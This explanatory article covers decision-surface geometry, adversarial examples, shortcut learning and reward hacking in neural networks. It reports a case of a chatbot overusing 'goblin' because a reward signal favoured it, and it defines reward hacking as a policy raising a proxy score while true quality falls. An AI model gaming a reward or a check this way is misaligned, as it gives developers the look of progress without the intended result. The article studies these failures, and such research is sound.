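# Sharp corners in neural network decision surfaces and the unintended solutions found there

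## What a decision surface is and where it can be sharp

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step to improve the network's score on a measurable objective. The objective is a proxy for what the designers want, so a network can raise its score in a way nobody intended, without doing what they want. Researchers call such unintended solutions shortcuts, reward hacking or specification gaming, depending on the setting. One popular picture, which fits some cases much better than others, places them in "sharp corners" of the surface that the network's scores form over all its possible inputs.

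A harmless example of an unintended solution comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in the chatbot's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" rose by 52%. Staff later compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same task that did not. They found that one reward signal, meant to encourage a playful style in an optional "Nerdy" personality, also tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward did not apply.

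### Scores and boundaries

A network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel values x and returns a score f_i(x) for each class i. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If each score is plotted as a height above the space of all possible inputs, the heights form the decision surface. The term also applies to networks that output a reward or a choice of action.

The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where their scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, work with the difference f_i(x) − f_j(x), which is positive where i scores higher, negative where j does, and zero on the boundary. With three or more classes, crossing a tie between two of them doesn't change the network's answer if a third class scores higher. For example, if "cat" and "dog" tie at 2 while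 "horse" scores 5, the network answers "horse" on both sides of the tie. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) therefore excludes from the active boundary any tie between classes that don't have the highest score.

Language models fit the same scheme. They write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each step is a classification over the whole vocabulary. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, give the figures for a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters. It has 151,936 tokens to choose from and sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, which makes roughly 10^169,790 decision regions, too many to map. So they compare only the two most probable outputs for a given prompt and use the squared gap between their log-probabilities as a height, which falls to zero on the boundary.

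### Why a ReLU network bends

A neural network has layers of units between its input and its scores. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and passes z through an activation function. The classic choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). A ReLU unit is off (outputs 0) when z is negative and outputs z when z is positive.

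As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its scores are linear in x (plus a constant). When a unit switches on, it adds a new term to the sum. The term is zero at that point, so the score does not jump, but its slope changes. For example, f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) is zero for negative x, then rises with slope 1 to a height of 1 at x = 1. There the second unit switches on and the score falls with slope −1, forming a peak.

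With more inputs, the stretches of constant slope become flat-sided regions, or polyhedra. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, describe how these regions fit together. A unit in the first layer switches along a straight line if there are two inputs, or a flat plane if there are more. A unit in a later layer switches along a surface that bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's switching line, because the slope of its inputs changes there. In their illustration, three first-layer units cut the plane into seven regions, and one second-layer unit's switching line passes through six of these and splits each in two. They also prove that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, however deep or wide the network is.

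The decision boundary has the same structure. Suppose class 1 has the score max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) and class 2 always has the score 1. Where both inputs are positive, the boundary is the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₂ is negative, its unit outputs 0 and the boundary is the line x₁ = 1. Where x₁ is negative, the boundary is x₂ = 1. The boundary therefore has three straight pieces and two bends. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (Vallin, Larsson and Larson, 2023) shows that, outside special cases, the boundary of a network of this kind with d inputs and one layer of d units has 2^d − 2^m flat pieces, where m is a whole number that depends on the parameters. The example has d = 2 and m = 0. With ten inputs, the count can reach 1,023. Paiton and colleagues have measured how strongly the boundaries of trained networks curve near real images.

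Many current networks have no literal corners. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the language models that use a unit called SwiGLU. SwiGLU uses a smooth function, so a gradual curve replaces the hinge at zero.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

In supervised learning, the network learns from examples labeled with the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the standard setup as a distribution over pairs of an input and its answer, a loss function that measures how wrong an output is, and a class of functions to choose from. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples. The designers care about the inputs the network will receive later, but training uses only a finite sample.

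Different functions can fit the same training data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose the target is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The plain unit max(0, x) and the tent from above both fit these points perfectly, but at x = 3 the plain unit gives 3 and the tent gives −1. Because the training loss is zero for both, which one the network learns depends on everything else about the training run, including the architecture, the starting parameters and the rule for updating them.

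Real networks have far more room of this kind. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) never found more than one image in the same linear region of standard image classifiers, from the start of training to the end. The number of possible regions grows exponentially with the number of units, so a large network can have vastly more regions than training images, leaving most regions empty. The loss doesn't directly measure the surface in these empty regions, but training still constrains it. Balestriero and colleagues also show that changing the parameters of a single unit alters many regions at once, so fitting the data in one region changes the surface in others. This dependence lets a network give sensible answers to new inputs, but it can equally well produce answers that nobody chose.

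Reinforcement learning trains an agent without showing it the right answers. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to get more reward. When developers train a language model this way, the model is the policy and its responses are the actions. Most things people want from a chatbot have no formula for the reward, so developers ask people (or another AI) to compare pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response the judges prefer. They then train the policy to get higher scores from the reward model.

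Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r*(x, y) for the true value of response y to prompt x and r̃(x, y) for the proxy reward that training uses in its place. Nobody can observe r* in full. Reward hacking happens when training shifts the policy towards responses that raise r̃ while r* gets worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses a slightly wider definition, which only requires that the policy improve the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The goblins fit this wider definition. Whether they also fit the narrower one depends on whether a stray goblin makes an answer worse, and OpenAI acknowledges that a single one could be charming.

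Gaps in the training data matter more when a reward model is used to train a policy than in ordinary classification. An ordinary classifier takes inputs as they come, and many of them resemble its training data, but policy training searches for outputs that score highly. Wang and colleagues point out that strong optimisation for a higher score moves the policy into regions that were thinly represented in the reward model's training data. The reward model's scores are least reliable in those regions.

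### Three meanings of "sharp corner"

People who say that a network has found a sharp corner may mean any of three things.

A "sharp corner" may mean a bend in a boundary made of flat pieces. ReLU units produce these bends, and anyone with the weights can compute them. Even a ReLU network that does its job perfectly has many of them. Language models with smooth units have none, yet Wang and colleagues list many reward hacks in language models. These bends therefore cannot be what makes unintended solutions possible.

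A sharp corner may mean a narrow peak, a small patch where the score is far higher than in its surroundings. To show that a solution sits on one, a researcher has to change the solution slightly and see the score collapse. A solution on a narrow peak can still be correct. The answer to 7 × 8 is an example, since 56 earns full marks and 57 earns none. Showing that a score is undeserved therefore requires a separate check of the solution's true quality. Whether reward models have such peaks can only be settled with evidence from reward models themselves.

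Or they may mean an extreme point of the set of possible behaviours. If a reward rises steadily with the length of an answer, the best-scoring answer is the longest one the system allows. The surface there is an even slope with no bend or peak, and the maximum is at the edge only because answers can't get any longer. A behaviour that moves closer to its limit as optimisation pressure grows would be evidence of this.

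Some unintended solutions fit none of the three. Wang and colleagues give the example of a flawed evaluator that assigns the same score to a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument. Both then lie on the same plateau, so the shape of the surface doesn't distinguish them.

It is unclear whether the goblin example reflects a sharp peak in the reward. OpenAI measured how often the reward favoured creature words, but did not publish how quickly the reward fell when the wording changed, which is the evidence needed to show a peak. The preference appeared in three quarters of the datasets, which looks more like a gentle slope over a wide area than a sharp peak.

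### Sharp with respect to what

A surface can also be sharp in one set of directions and flat in another. In the one-parameter network f = w·x, with parameter w = 0.01 and input x = 1,000, raising the input by 1 changes the output by 0.01, while raising the parameter by 1 changes it by 1,000. Whether this function is sharp therefore depends on whether the input or the parameter is changing.

For an image classifier, the usual concern is sharpness over inputs, where a small change to the picture changes the answer while the parameters stay fixed. For a reward model, the prompt stays fixed and the response varies, so the relevant sharpness is over outputs or actions. Sharpness over parameters is about how the training loss, or an agent's total reward, changes when the weights shift a little. A flat maximum is a high-scoring solution whose score barely falls under small changes, and a claim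 of flatness should specify whether those changes are to the weights or to the behaviour. Evidence about one kind of sharpness is not enough to establish another, because a policy can sit on a flat maximum over its parameters, and so survive further training almost intact, while producing outputs that the reward model would score very differently after a small edit.

### Measuring steepness

The standard measure is Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

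|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·||x − y||

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ||x − y|| is the distance between them. Suppose a score is 5 at one input and 8 at another that lies 0.1 away. The score has changed by 3 over a distance of 0.1, so L must be at least 30.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that for a smooth function on an unbroken input space, the smallest L that works equals the steepest slope anywhere, so one steep spot is enough to make it large. The paper's table of activation functions contains only small constants: 1 for ReLU, about 1.13 for the smooth alternative GELU, and 1/2 for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. A network's steepness comes mostly from its weights and depth. Each layer has its own constant, and the product of these constants is an upper limit on the network's constant. Ten layers that can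 each at most double a distance give a limit of 1,024. The true constant is often lower, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most.

Self-attention, the operation language models use to relate the tokens of a text to one another, has no single constant that bounds its steepness over all possible inputs. Luo and colleagues explain that the bound grows with the length of the sequence and the size of the input. A bound does exist within a limited neighbourhood, so any figure for a language model's steepness needs to come with the range of inputs it applies to.

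The Lipschitz constant alone cannot describe how a boundary bends, because it measures only how steeply the scores can change. In the example with three straight pieces, multiply both scores by 100. The scores still tie at the same inputs, so the boundary stays in place and still turns by 45 degrees at each bend, but the steepest slope of the class 1 score rises from about 1.4 to about 141. Balestriero and colleagues make the general point with a formula for the angle between neighbouring pieces, which does not change when the parameters are scaled up.

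The Lipschitz constant L limits how narrow a peak can be. If L = 2, the input must move a distance of at least 5 for the score to fall by 10, so a tall peak can't be very narrow. A small L still allows a broad region of undeserved high scores.

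## The shape of decision boundaries near real data

Much of what researchers know about decision boundaries near real inputs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that the network's answer changes although the right answer does not. For example, a network may label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" after pixel changes that a person can hardly see.

Finding an adversarial example takes the same calculus as training. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats this in many small steps. Whenever the total change exceeds a chosen limit ε, the attack reduces it to that limit.

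Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(x, y) over inputs x with labels y. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write the adversarial version as

minimise the average of max_δ L(x + δ, y),

where δ ranges over all changes within the limit. In practice, developers search at each step for the most damaging small change to each image and train the network to label the altered image correctly.

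### Measuring the boundary around an image

Paiton and colleagues measured boundaries around 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), or a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly across all the numbers, alters each by about 0.002, less than half of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

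The networks were a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, both standard image classifiers. Each had an ordinarily trained version and an adversarially trained version with a training limit of 0.5. All 100 images, ten from each class, were ones the networks classified correctly.

The method first searches for the shortest change δ that makes the network give a wrong answer while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The solver minimises 1/L + κ·||δ||, where L is the loss for the correct class and κ sets the weight on length. It then searches for the shortest change at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on until it has 50. The solver may miss the shortest change, so each distance it finds is an upper limit on the true one.

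Finding many short paths from an image to the decision boundary, all at right angles to the shortest one, means that the boundary comes close to the image on many sides. If the boundary near the image were flat, the shortest path would run straight at it, and every direction at right angles to that path would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it.

Narrow spikes could still produce 50 short directions if the boundary were farther away between them. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the space spanned by the directions they had found, and located the boundary along each by repeatedly halving the interval that contained it.

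They also measured how the boundary bends. At each point, a path along a smooth surface curves like a circle of some radius, and its curvature is one divided by that radius. A flat surface has zero curvature. The principal curvatures are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions that includes the most strongly curved ones. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. The team computed them from the first and second derivatives of the score difference f_i − f_j, for 50 images and ten directions per image.

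### Close on many sides, and gently curved

The networks' accuracy at different distances shows how near the boundaries are. This table gives this accuracy for changes along the nearest direction and the tenth nearest.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, nearest | Ordinary training, tenth | Adversarial training, nearest | Adversarial training, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
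| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A change of 0.25 was enough to make the ordinary network misclassify nearly every image along the nearest direction and about nine in ten along the tenth. The solver found all 50 directions for every image. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly from one direction to the next, with the largest increases among the first few, and the changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth.

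The random directions gave the same result. In most images the boundary stayed close between the 50 axes, though in a minority it was much farther away there. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions around natural images, and that this contradicts two earlier hypotheses, that adversarial examples are isolated points and that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them.

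Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the data and flattened it. The training method affected both distance and curvature far more than the architecture did. Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby, and for most classes the neighbours became more varied, so a picture of a cat had more kinds of wrong answer around it. The team interprets this as a weaker link between closeness in the input space and closeness in meaning.

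At every point the team examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and it curved more strongly within the adversarial directions than within random ones. The curvature formula needs second derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have at its bends, so the team measured curvature in separate networks trained with ELU, a smooth activation function. They didn't measure the literal corners of a ReLU boundary, and they list networks with non-smooth activations as future work. Their evidence against sharp protrusions therefore comes from the distances, and from curvature in networks that have no corners.

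The result is also limited in scope, since fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available and the solver picked them because they were short. The team excluded the many random directions that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, which left at least 40% of the total for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The result was weaker on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the solver found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images and the boundaries were much farther away.

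The misclassified regions around a CIFAR-10 image are broad in dozens of directions at once, not narrow pockets as adversarial examples are usually pictured. They can still be extremely rare, in that a randomly chosen input almost never falls into one. The next experiment shows how both can be true.

### A wrong boundary that passes ten million tests

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task simple enough that they could check the learned boundary exactly. The data are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on. Any boundary that stays in the gap between the spheres classifies every point correctly.

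A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. An attack then started from a correctly classified point and raised the loss step by step. After every step it moved the point back onto its own sphere, so the correct label never changed and the point remained an input the data could have contained. The attack found errors, on average only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

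A second network shows what had gone wrong. Its hidden units square their inputs, and as a result its boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, with the equation

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The boundary is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With the full training procedure, the network reached a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues limited it to a million training points, it again made no errors in 10 million samples per sphere, but 325 of its 500 α's were outside the permitted range (the caption to their histogram gives 394). Most axes of the ellipsoid were wrong.

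This happens because the errors cancel. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the left side of the equation is a weighted average of the α's. A random point spreads its weight over all 500 axes, so the average comes out close to 0.8 even if individual α's are far too high or too low. A point along an axis with α = 1.2 puts all its weight on that axis, so the network places it on the wrong sphere. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but an attack can move towards one.

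More training doesn't necessarily help. Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The objective rewarded confidence on typical points, and the network could become more confident on those by misclassifying rare ones.

They then proved that any classifier for this task that makes errors, however it works, must have them close by. If it classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

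Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate thus only a little more than doubles the distance. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole, so even a small cap around a pole has to reach almost to the equator.

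The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so it doesn't rule out one that makes none. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that comes close to zero errors on the same task with modest amounts of data. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. Linking all pairs of points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. A person could also notice that every point lies at one of two distances from the center. Ordinary network training has no step that searches for such a rule.

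Real photographs don't lie on spheres, and nobody has proved the same bound for them. The result is still a warning about testing, because a model can classify millions of random samples correctly even when its decision boundary is wrong along most of its axes.

### Why random noise misses the problem

Adding random noise to test inputs and checking whether the answer changes mostly fails to reveal which inputs an attack can flip, as Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a small network on each. For every image that an attack could flip, they tried 2,000 random changes at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful attack. Even at ten times the length, when the aeroplane was hard for a person to make out, most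 random changes left the network's answer the same.

Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a score is the sum of 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves every pixel value by 0.004 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 0.12. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel and the typical change is about 0.002, roughly 55 times smaller. This ratio is the square root of 3,072, so it grows with the size of the image.

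Sutton and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised task. Two classes of points fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres lie a small distance ε on either side of a flat boundary. The balls overlap almost completely, but in high dimensions nearly all points are still on the correct side, at a distance of about ε. A change slightly longer than ε can therefore flip almost any point. If the points are spread evenly, the probability that a random change of length up to δ flips a random point is at most

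(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

With ε = 0.05 and n = 196,608, a common image size, random changes of length up to 2.5 succeed at most about twice in a billion attempts, although a change in the right direction needs to be only a fiftieth as long. The result extends to curved boundaries and less regular data.

The CIFAR-10 measurements fit the same explanation. Only about 13% of a random change's length lies along any given 50 of the 3,072 directions, so most of the change is in directions where the boundary is not particularly close.

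Training with random noise doesn't work well as a defense against attacks either. When Sutton and colleagues trained networks on images with large amounts of random noise, accuracy fell sharply and the networks remained about as easy to attack. They conclude that finding or removing this weakness requires a directed search, as in adversarial training.

### Predictive but fragile features

High-dimensional geometry explains how a few errors can be close to nearly every image, but not why independently trained networks tend to fail on the same altered images. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the images that are useful for predicting the label but so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy uses them like any others.

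Their definitions make this precise for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays at or above some positive value even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Features that pass the first test and fail the second are the fragile ones. (Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust.)

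"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether the small alterations that fool a network contain patterns that help classify normal images. It uses a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. Each CIFAR-10 image was altered slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and was then labelled with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "ship" but still look like a dog. The only useful link between image and label was the alteration. A new network trained on this set got 63.3% of normal, correctly labelled test images right, where guessing would give 10%.

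In a second, harder version of the test, every class had a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labeled ships. The visible content of the images now consistently matched the wrong answer on the normal test, but the new network still scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the scores were 87.9% for the first version and 64.4% for the second.

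The adversarial changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class, since these results would be hard to explain if the changes were meaningless noise. This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, because two networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile patterns. In a further experiment, attacks on the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from such altered images.

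Some of the 63.3% may come from robust information about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that the alterations also leak a small amount of this information. This objection applies less to the fixed-label version, because its robust features point to the wrong class.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no fragile features and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. The errors on the concentric spheres look like this kind, because the true rule there is robust and the network fitted it badly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in the same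 sense as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

### Features that share the same space

Newer work studies the network's internal activations. The activations of a layer with 512 units form a point in 512-dimensional space, where at most 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another. Networks seem to represent many more features than this by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps rarely matter because most features are absent from most inputs.

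An attacker can make them matter. If v_i is the direction of feature i and a_i its strength, then the network's reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i),

where the sum runs over all other features. The first term is the true strength and the rest is interference. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.1 changes the reading by 0.01, but raising all 100 together changes it by 1.

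Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in small networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data led the networks to pack in more of them and become easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped only where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit and halved the average interference.

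In a full-size image classifier, a ResNet18, they could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, not whether superposition causes fragility, because no method exists for setting the amount of superposition in such a network. There is also no way to measure it directly, so they used a proxy, the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the activations from a small number of separate features. The error was lower for the more robust classifiers, which suggests less superposition and supports the claim that robustness reduces it. The result leaves open how much of the fragility of real classifiers comes from superposition.

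Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived that the most effective attack on a small linear network changes the input in proportion to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions for the true class and the target class. Attacks that projected gradient descent found without the formula had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted change, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. As the feature directions of separately trained networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

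Stevinson and colleagues then found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, a more recent type of image classifier. They had built a narrow layer into most of these models to force classes to overlap. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it.

The fragile-feature and superposition accounts are therefore compatible, since the first describes which patterns in the data a network uses and the second describes how it stores them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two using the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis. Of 100 artificial features, 30 had a large amplitude and counted as robust, while the other 70 had a small amplitude and counted as fragile. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at every level of rarity tested. The network then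 had fewer features to store, so they overlapped less.

The result is tidy partly because of how the test was set up. The fragile features were 30 times weaker than the robust ones, which almost guaranteed that a small attack could drown them out. The network also reconstructed numbers rather than classifying anything. Elimadi acknowledges both simplifications, and the explanation still needs to be tested on real images.

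### Stable networks that training does not find

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove that fixing the number and width of a ReLU network's layers before training can make instability unavoidable. Their theorem applies to certain two-class tasks and, given enough data, holds with high probability. A network of the chosen size can label every training and validation point correctly, but every network of that size, however it is trained, misclassifies some of these points after a tiny change to at most two coordinates. A ReLU network of a different size is both accurate and stable on the same data.

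The proof uses a specially built task in which the correct label depends only on the first coordinate, x₁, and alternates in ever narrower bands. In one version, the label is 0 for x₁ between 1/2 and 1, 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on. In the data, however, the second coordinate is a tiny number δ when the label is 1 and zero when the label is 0. A network can therefore classify every point correctly by multiplying the second coordinate by 1/δ, but changing that coordinate by δ then flips its answer. A stable network has to follow the bands in x₁ instead, which takes another change of slope for each band. A ReLU network of fixed size can have only a limited number of slope changes, so it can't follow the bands if the data has enough of them.

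Bastounis and colleagues note that the second coordinate is a fragile feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Using it is also a shortcut. Adversarial training can't make a network of the chosen size both accurate and stable in this setting, because no network of that size can be both.

How far the theorem applies to real classifiers depends on its assumptions. The labels come from a family of functions made for the proof, and the labels of real images, such as photographs of cats and dogs, probably don't alternate in infinitely many bands. The number of training and validation points must also be at least, up to an unspecified constant, the product of the layer widths (each plus one) raised to the power 1.5. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units this is about a billion points. For ten such layers it is about 10^45, more than any dataset will ever contain. The theorem shows that accurate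 training can produce unstable networks even though stable ones exist, but not that this is why today's image classifiers are fragile.

### Does adversarial training treat the cause?

If networks fail because they rely on fragile features, making those features useless should remove the cause. Ilyas and colleagues found direct evidence for this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training images to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks, was accurate and considerably more robust than usual.

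Experiments with people suggest the same thing. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, limiting the length of the image changes to at most 10, and then attacked them with changes of up to 30. Two typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart. The attacks also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed the images for less than a second, while random changes of the same length had no effect on people. Attacks on these networks therefore had to alter pictures in ways that affect human perception, as one would expect if the networks' boundaries had moved closer to human ones.

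Adversarial training can be seen as a patch because developers have to choose which changes the attacker may make, up to a limit ε, and the network learns to resist those. In measurements by Paiton and colleagues, accuracy along the nearest direction fell from 65.4% at the training limit of 0.5 to 36.3% at twice that limit. Adversarial training also assumes that every image within the limit keeps its original label. This is reasonable for faint changes to a photograph, but it gives no guidance for inputs unlike anything in the training data, which a strong search for high scores tends to produce. To train against those inputs, developers would need correct labels for them, which often nobody has.

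The evidence from images shows that adversarial training changes what networks respond to, well beyond the exact attacks used in training. But that evidence concerns small changes to pictures that people can label at a glance, and none of it shows that adversarial training would protect a network against an unrestricted search.

Larger vision models seem to make some choices more as people do. One test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People classify these pictures by shape about 96% of the time. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, reached 87%, higher than any model before it. It is unclear how much of this came from size, because developers also changed their training methods and datasets as models grew. The test does not measure adversarial robustness. A model that prefers shapes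 to textures can still change its answer after a small, well-chosen alteration to the picture, and large models continue to do so.

### Robustness in 2026

Adversarial examples remain unsolved in 2026. According to Paiton and colleagues, researchers widely regard adversarial training as the best available defence. In their measurements, it raised accuracy under a change of length 0.5 from zero to about 65%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.3% to 90.8%. A change of that length, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about two brightness levels out of 255. Roughly a quarter of the images that the network classifies correctly therefore still fail under a change that few people would notice.

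Researchers have not agreed on an explanation for adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues write that they "remain poorly understood at a mechanistic level", and offer interference as an addition to earlier explanations. The fragile-features explanation has the best evidence from real images, because networks trained only on such features could classify normal photographs. The superposition explanation makes the most exact predictions, mostly in small or specially built networks. The geometric results and the instability theorem are proofs, but they are about artificial tasks.

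## Shortcut rules that fit the training data

An unintended solution can arise without a sharp region. A simple rule can give the right answer on the whole training set, and on any test set collected the same way, yet still differ from the rule the designers wanted. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut if removing or moving an incidental cue makes it fail.

### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the objects appeared in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

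Let u be the object's distance to the right of the centre and v its distance above the centre. The location rule labels the object a star if u·v is positive and a moon if u·v is negative. The decision boundary is a cross through the middle of the picture, and the score changes gradually on both sides of it. The boundary has a corner where the two lines meet, but the corner doesn't cause the errors, since the rule labels a moon anywhere in the top right quarter a star.

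At least two other rules fit the same training pictures. One is to classify by shape, as people would. Another is to count white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules give the same answers on pictures made in the same way, so testing on such pictures can't tell them apart. A large moon at the top left would distinguish pixel counting from the other two, because the pixel count gives "star" while location and shape both give "moon".

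The choice of network also matters. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, which has separate weights for every position in the picture. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, would have prevented this shortcut.

### From useless rules to the intended one

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four classes, each contained in the one before. The table gives examples from the stars and moons.

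| Class of rules | Example |
|---|---|
| All possible rules | Answer "star" whenever the picture has a white pixel |
| Rules that fit the training pictures | Memorise each training picture and its label |
| Rules that also work on new pictures made the same way | Use location, or count white pixels |
| Rules that also work when positions and sizes change | Use shape |

Researchers ordinarily test a network on a random part of the data held back from training. This reveals memorisation but not shortcuts, because the held-back data contain the same cues that the shortcuts rely on.

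Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) define shortcut rules formally in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, where they call them "false structures". A false structure is a rule that agrees with the true rule on every training image but disagrees with it on at least one other image. The probability of meeting an image on which the two rules disagree measures the harm of learning the false structure.

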